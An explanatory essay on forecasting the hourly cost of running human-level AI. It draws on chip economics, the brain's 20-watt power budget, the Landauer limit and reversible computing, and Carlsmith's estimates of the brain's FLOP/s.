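# Using brains and physical limits to forecast the cost of running AI

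## What a forecast of AI running costs has to estimate

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer, a translation or a piece of software. It costs money every time because it occupies expensive chips and uses electricity. Training, which creates the model, is also expensive, but a developer pays for a training run once and then pays for inference every hour that anyone uses the model. A forecast of running costs has to estimate how low the hourly cost of inference could fall for a model that works about as well as a person.

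Besides price charts, forecasters can use two physical facts. The human brain does human-level work on about 20 watts, the power of a small light bulb. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use each time it erases a bit of information. Both facts serve as anchors, which are known quantities that a forecast can start from or be checked against. They are amounts of power and energy, so a forecaster needs a few units and some arithmetic to convert them to dollars.

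### The units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022 that is still used for comparison, does about 10^15 FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros). An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^15 and 10^17 are two orders of magnitude apart. Some quantities in these forecasts are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so a factor of two is minor by comparison.

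Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Fewer bits make the arithmetic less exact, but AI models tolerate this surprisingly well. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, gives a rough rule that halving the precision doubles the operations a chip can do per second. The H100's 10^15 FLOP/s is for 16-bit arithmetic. By the same rule, a chip can do about four times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16, so a FLOP/s figure is ambiguous without its precision.

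Energy efficiency is the number of operations a chip performs per joule of energy, measured in FLOP/J. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's FLOP/s by its power in watts gives its FLOP/J. Epoch AI gives 1,000 watts as a round figure for one AI chip at full load. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision at that power has an efficiency of 10^12 FLOP/J.

Language models read and write text in tokens, each often a short word or part of a longer one. The investment firm BOND cites OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 English words. Tokens are a useful unit for forecasting running costs because companies sell inference by the token, and because a model's work is easy to calculate as the number of tokens times the operations per token.

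### The cost identity

With those units, the cost of running a model comes down to one line:

**cost of an hour of work = operations needed × (share of chip purchase cost per operation + energy per operation × electricity price)**

The number of operations a task needs depends mostly on software. A better-designed model can do the same task with fewer operations, and a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers uses more. The forecaster also has to adjust this estimate because a model may do more or less work in an hour than a person would.

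A chip lasts for years, so a forecaster has to decide how much of its price to assign to each hour. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated the cost of training runs as hardware plus energy. They charged each hour for the value a chip loses as better chips come out, using a rate at which a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. In a May 2026 model of a typical American data centre, Epoch AI instead spread the purchase price over the hardware's working life and added a charge for the capital tied up, which together come to about 24% of the price per year.

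The H100, for example, sold for about $34,000 at release. At 24% of that price a year, the chip costs $8,160 a year, or 93 cents for each hour of the year. (The method of Cottier and colleagues gives about $1.25 an hour for a new chip.) Electricity adds about 11 cents an hour, assuming the chip uses one kilowatt, cooling and power distribution add 14%, and power costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. The total is a little over a dollar an hour. At its full rated speed, the chip could do 3.6 × 10^18 operations in that hour, so 10^18 operations would cost roughly 29 cents.

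Real workloads never reach a chip's full rated speed. The share they reach is the chip's utilisation, which a forecast must include because the chip's purchase price is the same however much it is used. At one-third utilisation, the purchase cost per operation is three times what it would be at full speed.

Much of the idleness comes from memory. A chip has to fetch the model's numbers before it can multiply them, and its arithmetic units sit idle while it does. A count of operations alone can therefore mislead. In an analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page in November 2026, Jason Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. An identity based on FLOP can account for this through the utilisation figure, but only if somebody has measured utilisation for that chip and model.

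The identity also leaves out the building, the network and the staff. The Epoch AI model, which covers a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment, estimates the full cost of ownership at $8.5 million a year per megawatt. Its inputs for electricity (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 14% overhead, equipment drawing 71% of its maximum power on average) imply that electricity accounts for about $590,000 of that, or 7%. Servers make up 60%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The two terms in the brackets therefore cover about two-thirds of the total, and a careful forecaster scales up the purchase term to include the rest.

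A forecast of running costs depends more on how long the computing equipment lasts than on the price of electricity. Under the same model, the gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Doubling the price of electricity would add about $0.6 billion.

Energy is a useful basis for a forecast for two reasons. First, it is the only part of the hardware bill that can be estimated from brains and physical limits, since no law of physics sets the price of a chip. Second, Epoch AI finds that computation per watt and computation per dollar have so far improved at roughly the same rate, so the watts drawn per dollar of chips have stayed about flat. Efficiency has therefore been a fair proxy for hardware cost, but this pattern comes from one industry over about a decade and could break. If chips became very cheap, electricity would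 make up most of the remaining cost.

### What brains, physics and trends can prove

The brain gives the simplest calculation in the subject. A human brain uses [about 400 kilocalories a day](), or 20 watts.

*The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, a survey of energy flows in nature, gives the brain's power use as 20 watts. Over 24 hours, that comes to 0.48 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about five cents at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. That price is reasonable for a large buyer. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, put the average price in August 2026 at 9.64 cents for American industry and 18.16 cents for households. At ten cents, a 1,000-watt AI chip, which draws as much power as fifty brains, uses $2.40 of electricity a day.

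The five-cent figure doesn't require an estimate of how many operations the brain does. In the identity, operations multiplied by energy per operation equals energy, which physiologists can measure. A forecaster needs the number of operations only to know how a digital chip would do the same work, and that number is much harder to estimate. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's work, given the right software.

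Carlsmith compares the reasoning to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to span the river, but a better engineer might need far fewer. Similarly, the brain proves that 20 watts is enough for some physical system to do human-level work. It doesn't prove that 20 watts is the minimum, or that anyone can build such a system out of silicon. Nobody has built one yet, and the figure of five cents a day covers only its electricity. The cost of the hardware can't be inferred from the brain.

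Physical limits provide the opposite kind of evidence, because they show what is impossible. If a forecast has ordinary chips using less energy per operation than the Landauer limit allows, the forecast is wrong, however smooth the trend behind it. But the limit constrains only one term of the identity, the energy per operation, and not the number of operations or the price of the chip. It also applies only to computing that erases information. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, suggests reversible computing, which avoids such erasure, as a possible way past the limit. Even when a limit is distant, progress may not reach it, and Forethought adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before then.

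Neither anchor has a date attached, so a forecaster also needs trends to estimate dates. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Whether a trend will continue depends on what caused it, and a falling price can have several causes at once, including better chips, better software and thinner profit margins.

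Small disagreements about a trend also become large over a long forecast. Epoch AI says in one sentence that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year and that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, but doubling every 2.7 years is only about 29% a year. The gap hardly matters over two or three years, but over ten years the first rate gives a 29-fold improvement and the second a 13-fold one.

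### How this differs from Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), the best-known forecast to start from the brain, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, and from that when somebody might be able to afford it. The cost of running such a system was only an input to the forecast.

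Cotra's main formula multiplies three quantities. The first is the computation the model does per "subjective second", a second of work at human speed. The second is the effective horizon, roughly how long the model must act before there is a useful signal about whether it did well. The third is the number of horizon-length periods it needs to learn from, which grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Cotra's central value for the first quantity was about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, about ten times her central estimate for the brain. The effective horizon was her largest source of uncertainty, with anything from one second to several years plausible.

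The median estimates for training ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon. At 10^16 FLOP per second, even the low figure is enough computation to run the finished model at human speed for 10^15 seconds, or about 32 million years. Cotra also considered anchors that had little to do with running costs, such as the computation done over all of evolution and the amount of information in the human genome.

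A forecast of running costs needs only the computation per second and the chip and electricity prices that convert it into money, not the horizon or the training data. This makes running costs easier to forecast than training costs, and less sensitive to error. If the brain estimate is ten times too high, the estimated running cost is also ten times too high. In Cotra's model, the same mistake makes the training estimate more than ten times too high, because an AI model that computes more also has more parameters and so needs more training data.

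In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander concluded that Cotra's forecast had been roughly right about the growth of spending and the price of computation, but that it had badly missed the trend in software. Relying mainly on one study of image classifiers, she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Alexander uses a later estimate of 200%. This error did more harm than the strange-looking anchors, and it did much to push the central forecast into the 2050s, which now looks too late. Software efficiency matters just as much to the cost of inference.

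Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended the method more modestly, as a way to put limits on a date. The method is better suited to putting limits on running costs, because the brain's measured 20 watts and a physical minimum for energy use are firmer starting points than a guess about how long a machine must train.

A forecaster starts with the physical minimum, which requires no assumptions about brains or software, then estimates how much computation the brain does and how close it comes to that minimum. Next, the forecaster estimates how far ordinary chips can improve, whether more exotic hardware could do better, and how many operations today's models use, and uses price trends to estimate how quickly costs will change. The forecaster can then fill in the identity and ask how many copies of a model the world's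 chips could run at once, and what cheap inference would do to rules that govern AI by limiting computation.

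## Working out the least energy physics allows

Computers constantly discard information. They overwrite old values in memory, and many of their basic operations give results that don't reveal the inputs. For example, a sum of 7 could come from 3 and 4 or from 5 and 2. Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), called such steps logically irreversible and argued that each one must release some heat, however good the engineering. His argument relies only on applying the second law of thermodynamics to a single bit.

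### Erasing one bit

Picture a particle that can rest in either of two valleys with a hill between them. In the left valley it stands for 0, and in the right valley for 1. Erasing the bit means leaving the particle in the right valley, wherever it started. (Erasing to 0 works the same way.)

Someone who knew where the particle was could get it into the right-hand valley without losing any energy. A particle already on the right needs no push. A particle on the left needs a push over the hill, but that energy comes back as it rolls down the other side. A computer, though, applies the same procedure whatever the bit holds. Landauer showed that no single push can work from both starting positions without friction. If one could, running the motion backwards would send a particle from one starting point to two different places, which is impossible under the laws of mechanics. With friction, the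 particle can settle in the right-hand valley from either start, but friction produces heat.

The amount of heat follows from entropy. A system's entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states it could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.

1. Before erasure, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. W is 2, so the entropy is k ln 2.
2. After erasure, the bit has only one possible state. W is 1, so the entropy is zero.
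3. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the bit lost.
4. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Q must therefore be at least kT ln 2.

Erasing one bit takes at least 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3% higher, at 2.97 × 10^-21 joules. One joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits at 300 kelvin.

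Most operations don't discard exactly one bit. The general rule, which D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026) apply in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, is that the minimum heat equals kT ln 2 times the entropy of the input minus the entropy of the output, both in bits. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Random inputs carry two bits of entropy. The output is 0 three times out of four, so it carries only 0.81 bits. The gate discards 1.19 bits, and the minimum heat is 0.82 kT. (Landauer worked through a small device that amounts to one AND gate and printed 1.18 kT, apparently the loss in bits without the factor of ln 2.)

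### Measuring the limit with a glass bead

The heat from one erasure is so small that nobody measured it for fifty years. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012) measured this heat using a single silica bead, two micrometres across, in water. A laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second held the bead and created the two valleys of Landauer's thought experiment.

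To erase the bit, they first turned the laser down over one second, which lowered the hill from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT. Then they moved the water cell past the laser, so that the water's drag pushed the bead towards the chosen valley with steadily growing force. Finally, they raised the hill again over another second. A camera recorded the bead's position about 500 times a second, and they calculated the heat from the position and the force. They typically averaged over more than 600 cycles.

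The average heat fell as they pushed more slowly, and it levelled off at the Landauer limit for the longest cycles, which lasted tens of seconds. In some single runs, random kicks from water molecules happened to do the pushing, so those runs released less heat than the limit and a few absorbed heat, but the average never fell below the limit.

The bead ended up in the wrong valley at least 5% of the time, and the theoretical minimum energy is lower for an incomplete erasure. At an 80% success rate, it is only 0.19 kT. In a fuller account, *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto dealt with this by averaging only the successful runs. Their fit gave 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow erasure, with an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT on each measurement. This agrees well with the theoretical 0.693 kT, though it relies on an approximation. In *High-precision test of Landauer's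 principle in a feedback trap* (2014), Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer repeated the test in a trap whose valleys existed only in the feedback software that steered the particle, and also reached the limit.

### From bits to floating-point operations

A forecaster needs the limit in FLOP/J, which means estimating how many bits a chip erases for each operation. Estimates differ widely.

Forethought estimates that an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits. The operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, which loses 8 bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. At 10 erasures per FLOP, the physical limit is about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J at 8-bit precision. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10^13 FLOP/J, which would leave room for a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

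Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, assumes 16 erasures for each 16-bit operation. A model with 65 billion parameters does two operations per parameter for every token, so its Landauer limit is about 6 × 10^-9 joules per token, which Tkachenko rounds to 10^-8. Current hardware uses about one joule. This gap is eight orders of magnitude rather than 6.5, mainly because one joule per token is only about 10^11 FLOP/J, a hundredth of Forethought's figure for today. The assumption about erasures contributes little to the difference. Forethought's figure is higher because it is based on what a chip can do, while Tkachenko's is based on the energy that running models use.

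Counting the parts of a real circuit gives much larger numbers. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, examined a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers using 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits, 368 transistors in total. They reduced this to 300 for a well-optimised design and assumed that only a tenth of the transistors switch in each operation, which gives 30 switches. Their upper estimate is 3,000 switches, because a practical processor also has control logic. Researchers who build classifiers out of logic gates use a rule of thumb of 100 gate operations per FLOP. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026) describes this as conservative because the true number is probably much higher.

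If every one of these events erased one bit at the Landauer limit, the ceilings at 300 kelvin would be:

| Erasures per FLOP | Where the number comes from | Precision | Ceiling (FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Forethought: inputs minus output, plus a little | 8-bit | 3.5 × 10^19 |
| 16 | Tkachenko: one number's worth of bits | 16-bit | 2.2 × 10^19 |
| 30 | Ho and colleagues: multiplier, a tenth of it switching | 4-bit | 1.2 × 10^19 |
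| 100 | Logic-gate rule of thumb | not specified | 3.5 × 10^18 |
| 3,000 | Ho and colleagues: multiplier with control logic | 4-bit | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| 148,000 | Every transistor on an H100, every clock cycle | 16-bit | 2.4 × 10^15 |

The rows use different precisions, so the circuit counts look closer to Forethought's than they are. Ho and colleagues assume that a multiplier's size grows with the square of its precision, so an 8-bit multiplier would need four times as many switches as a 4-bit one, or 120 to 12,000. The ceiling at 8 bits would then be between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^18 FLOP/J, ten to a thousand times lower than Forethought's.

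The counts differ because Forethought treats the operation as a single step from inputs to output and ignores most of what happens in between, while the circuit counts include every intermediate result that a chip produces and then discards. D'Ambrosia and colleagues make the same simplification as Forethought and point out that resetting the intermediate registers would take more energy. The low count is therefore better for estimating the physical limit, while the high count is better for estimating how much a chip built like today's would erase.

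Even 10 isn't a floor, because nothing in physics makes a single FLOP the natural unit. Suppose a language model picks each token from a list of 100,000, a choice that carries at most 17 bits. If a machine could go from text to token in one step while keeping the text, clearing the old token before writing the next would take at most 17 erasures, or 5 × 10^-20 joules. Tkachenko's count for the same token is about two trillion erasures. Nearly all of those are erasures of intermediate results, which a different design might avoid.

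### What speed and reliability add

Only an infinitely slow erasure reaches the Landauer limit exactly, because a faster one produces extra heat. Moving the bead through water takes a force proportional to its speed, so pushing it the same distance in half the time takes twice the force and produces twice the heat from drag. This extra heat is inversely proportional to the time allowed. For Bérut's bead, it was about 8 kT for a one-second push and 0.8 kT for a ten-second push. By the same formula, erasing the bead's bit in a nanosecond, roughly the pace of a computer chip, would produce 8 billion kT of heat.

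A smaller and more mobile element does far better. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the cheapest possible way to erase a bit of this kind in a time τ. If t is roughly the time the particle takes to drift across its own range at random, the minimum work lies between

**kT (ln 2 + t/2τ) and kT (ln 2 + 2t/τ).**

An erasure that takes ten times as long as t uses at most 0.2 kT more energy than the Landauer limit. One as short as t uses between about 1.7 and 3.9 times the limit. In principle, a chip could therefore erase a bit in a nanosecond and stay close to the limit if its elements responded in a tenth of a nanosecond or less. The early experiments produced three to six times as much extra heat as the best procedure would have.

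Present memory chips don't follow this formula. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements on real memory cells in which the heat produced rose in proportion to how long the erasure took. Landauer had anticipated something like this. Some devices, such as the flip-flop circuits used in fast memory, draw power just to hold a bit, so they waste more energy when erasure takes longer.

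Quantum mechanics also limits speed, but the limit is far above the speed of current chips. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, found signs that the shortest possible time for an erasure is about ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. At room temperature this is 25 femtoseconds, and one clock cycle of an H100 lasts about 20,000 times longer. A better-known limit, the Margolus–Levitin theorem, ties a system's maximum speed to the energy it contains. That energy need not turn into heat, so the theorem doesn't set a minimum for the energy a computer consumes. AI hardware can also do more work by adding slow units in parallel, so a limit on each unit's speed matters even less.

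Reliability is a bigger problem for ordinary chips. Heat disturbs every element at random, and in Landauer's model a switch that dissipates energy E ends up in the wrong state with a probability of about e^(-E/kT). At the Landauer limit, where E is kT ln 2, that probability is one half. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If they all switched every cycle, limiting the whole chip to one error a year would take about 64 kT per switch, or some 90 times the Landauer limit. This agrees with Ho and colleagues, who allow one to two orders of magnitude for reliability. Neural networks tolerate small errors, but this doesn't reduce the energy much, since even accepting one error in every billion switches requires 21 kT per switch.

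Combining this with the 8-bit circuit counts lowers the ceiling to between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP/J, before accounting for the energy chips lose in their wires. That is only 30 to 3,000 times Forethought's figure for today, so most of the apparent 6.5 orders of magnitude of room for improvement depends on building computers very differently.

Reliability requires a high energy barrier, though, not a large loss of heat. In Bérut's experiment, the bead sat behind a barrier of more than 8 kT, but erasing the bit slowly released only about 0.7 kT because the laser lowered and raised the barrier gently. Ordinary chips discharge their transistors abruptly, which turns the stored energy into heat. A chip that recovered that energy could be both reliable and close to the limit.

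### Computing without erasing

In 1961 Landauer argued that a computer could not escape the limit by never erasing anything. If it saved every intermediate result, its memory would fill up, and somebody would eventually have to erase it.

Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to empty the memory without erasing it. The method has three stages:

1. The machine runs the program and records enough at every step to be able to undo it.
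2. It copies the answer into a blank part of memory. Copying onto blank memory loses no information, so it has no minimum cost.
3. It runs the whole program backwards, undoing each step and clearing the record as it goes.

At the end, the memory holds the original input and the answer, and everything else is blank again. This takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary computation. The bigger problem is memory, because the record grows with every step. Bennett reduced the memory needed by splitting a job into segments and clearing the record after each. A job with ν steps and a working memory of size s then needs about 2√(νs) of temporary storage, but the time doubles again. For a trillion steps and a working memory of a million units, that is two billion units instead of the trillion the simple method needs. Nesting segments inside segments might make storage grow only with the logarithm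 of ν, but the time could then grow as the square of ν.

The energy used to prepare blank memory must be counted. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, note that a machine with an endless supply of fresh memory could appear to beat the Landauer limit indefinitely, but only because someone else had spent the energy to prepare that memory. The limit describes machines that reuse their memory, as all practical ones must. Bennett's machine meets this condition because it returns its memory blank.

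Bennett (2011) argued in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that a circuit releases heat when it erases a bit, even if the program and its input determine the bit's value, because the circuit applies a procedure that would work on either value. He was answering critics who objected that such bits aren't random, so erasing them should remove no entropy and need release no heat. Rewriting the program in reversible steps avoids this waste. Bennett also conceded that Landauer's principle is in a sense only a restatement of the second law of thermodynamics, which is reassuring for a forecaster because few results in physics are more secure.

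Some experimental evidence also supports the idea that a computer can avoid this limit by not erasing information. In a test described in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), researchers moved charge through a resistor without erasing information and lost much less than kT ln 2 of energy. Landauer had come to accept the point by 1991, when he wrote in *Information is Physical* that there is no minimum amount of energy a computer must use per step.

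Tkachenko extends the idea to neural networks that compute by physical relaxation, like a set of springs settling into place, instead of by digital logic. In this model, a slow enough computation releases no heat, because the network has only one resting state for each input and therefore no old state to erase. At the fastest useful speed, the 65-billion-parameter model would need about 10^-14 joules per token, a millionth of the digital limit. The calculation assumes ideal materials and leaves out the energy needed to hold the weights in place and the attention mechanism that language models rely on.

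All of these schemes save energy by running slowly. In Bennett's model, a step that uses less than kT goes forward only slightly more often than it goes backward, and the computation's net speed is proportional to the energy spent on each step. Cutting the energy per step tenfold makes the machine ten times slower, so the same output requires ten times as many machines, or twenty times as many once the backward run is included. Since servers cost a data centre far more than electricity does, buying twenty times the hardware to save most of the electricity would cost far more than it saved. Reversible computing could lower the cost of running AI only if hardware became so cheap that energy made up most of the cost.

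## Estimating how much computation a human brain does

The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for a single operation. To estimate the cost of an hour of human-level work, a forecaster also needs to know how many operations the work takes. The brain is the only system known to do all of that work, so researchers can try to estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. They can't count the brain's own FLOP/s because it doesn't do floating-point arithmetic.

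*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the fullest attempt at an estimate. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and used four methods. The estimates assume that the computer has ample memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, though real chips often can't move data that fast.

### Counting the signals between neurons

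The brain contains about 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount determined by the synapse's strength. A neuron fires a spike when its voltage crosses a threshold.

The mechanistic method estimates how much arithmetic it would take to reproduce this signalling. It ignores anything inside a cell that never affects the signals the cell sends. The core of the calculation has three steps:

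1. About 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each make 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. If the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.
3. If each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith uses a lower firing rate than many earlier estimates, which often assumed about 100 spikes a second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain couldn't supply enough energy for that to be the average. Carlsmith relies mainly on Lennie (2003), who calculated from the energy each spike uses that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average about 0.16 spikes a second. At 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Electrode recordings tend to give higher rates, perhaps because they miss quiet cells.

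The low figure of one FLOP per arriving spike covers adding the synapse's strength to the neuron's voltage. Bartol and colleagues (2015) found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough for the addition. The high figure of 100 FLOP allows for a more detailed simulation. Sarpeshkar (2010), for instance, budgets 40 FLOP for simulating how a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

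Synapses also change strength as a person learns. No one knows what rule they follow, but gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, only about doubles the computation needed to run the network. Several of the experts accepted an allowance of 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning, which leaves the total in the same range after rounding to powers of ten. The arithmetic for deciding when each neuron fires also fits within the range if it takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron.

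The brain has other ways to signal, including chemicals that drift between cells and the activity of glia, its non-neuronal cells. Some of these clearly affect thinking. Carlsmith doubts that they add much to the total computation, because most are slower or less precisely targeted than spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but Zhu and colleagues (2012) estimate that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

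The result depends heavily on doing arithmetic only when a spike arrives at a synapse. A program that updated every synapse every millisecond would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, nearly all of them at synapses where no spike had arrived.

Counting parts can also overstate what a machine does. Suppose someone applied this method to a V100, an older Nvidia chip, without knowing how it worked. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second, so assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip can actually perform 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times less. Neurons may be redundant in a similar way. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Carlsmith finds the arguments for going below the range more convincing than those for going above it.

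### Comparing part of the brain with a program

The functional method estimates the brain's computation by measuring how much computation an existing program uses to do the job of one part of the brain, then scaling up to the whole brain. It doesn't require deciding which biological details matter.

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a natural starting point for estimating the whole brain's computation, because researchers know roughly what it does and can measure its inputs and outputs. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated its job as detecting edges and motion, and in his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. About a million fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. At ten detections a second per fibre, the retina does the equivalent of about 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times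 larger, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses, so the whole brain would do the equivalent of 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second.

But the retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells need far more computation, roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Part of the gap may be because these networks reproduce the cells' exact signals, while Moravec's program only had to extract useful information from the image. Also, no one has shown that the networks need to be so large.

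Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts images into categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the program would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match that speed. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires two guesses. In the middle scenario, sorting images occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and a program as good as a person would need 100 times more computation than EfficientNet-B2. The whole brain then comes to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

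Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up", and suspects that asking what share of the visual cortex the program replaces may be like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made similar comparisons and got lower figures. Drexler matched a speech recogniser that used 10^9 FLOP/s with at least 0.1% of the brain, which gives about 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and a translation program that used 10^11 FLOP/s with 1%, which gives about 10^13.

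The method involves less guesswork when the program does more of what a person does, so today's general-purpose models are a better basis for the estimate than an image classifier from 2019.

### Using the brain's power as a ceiling

The brain's power supply limits how many bits it can erase, whatever its mechanisms are. At body temperature, 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second at the Landauer limit. An ideal digital computer with the same power supply could do about 10^21 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision if each operation erased only 8 bits. Current multiplier circuits erase at least 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, according to Hänninen and colleagues (2011), which would lower the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

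These ceilings would be firm only if the brain's operations resembled FLOPs, and those operations may not. In principle, a brain could do elaborate calculations while erasing very few bits, as Bennett's reversible machine does. To match such a brain, a digital computer might need many FLOPs for every bit the brain erased.

Known facts about the brain's biology make this unlikely. A typical spike in the cortex releases between 10^10 and 10^11 kT of heat, at least about ten billion times the minimum for erasing a bit. Even one molecule of ATP, the fuel that powers cells, releases about 25 kT, and on 20 watts the brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules a second. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised the project, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. If so, 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.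 This argument rests more on a judgement about biology than on Landauer's principle, and Carlsmith doesn't regard the method as airtight.

### Comparing how fast brains and chips move data

A computer has to move data as well as calculate, and a good designer wouldn't give it much more capacity for either than the other can use. If the brain moves data about as fast as a known chip, it may also compute about as fast.

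Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 10^9 bytes a second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons. A V100 GPU, which does 10^14 FLOP/s, moves 3 × 10^11 bytes a second to other chips and 10^12 to and from its own memory. By this comparison, 10^14 FLOP/s or less would match the brain, since the V100 moves more data on both measures. But matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s if each synapse stores about one byte.

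*Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, bases its estimate on a supercomputer benchmark that measures how many links a machine can follow per second as it searches a large network. The page counts each spike that arrives at a synapse as one link, which gives the brain between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 links per second. Eight supercomputers did roughly 500 to 600 FLOP for every link they followed. At the same ratio, a brain would do between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

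The two answers differ by a factor of at least 100. Over the years, engineers have changed the balance between moving data and calculating in computers, and nobody knows which machine's balance is closest to the brain's. Carlsmith explored this method only briefly and gave it little weight.

### Matching a brain and simulating one

After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. He found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s most plausible, mainly because of the spike count.

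Other published figures go much higher. AI Impacts lists estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, some of which it doesn't consider credible. Many of the highest answer a different question, which is how much computation it would take to simulate a brain's biology. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated this for several levels of detail, and participants in their workshop considered three of them the most plausible:

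| Level of simulation | What the program tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Neurons, synapses and spikes | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Also the electrical state of each part of a cell | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Also the chemicals inside the cell | 10^25 |

The workshop participants' view is weak evidence about how much detail a brain simulation needs, because people who attend a workshop on brain emulation aren't typical neuroscientists. At the high end, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s.

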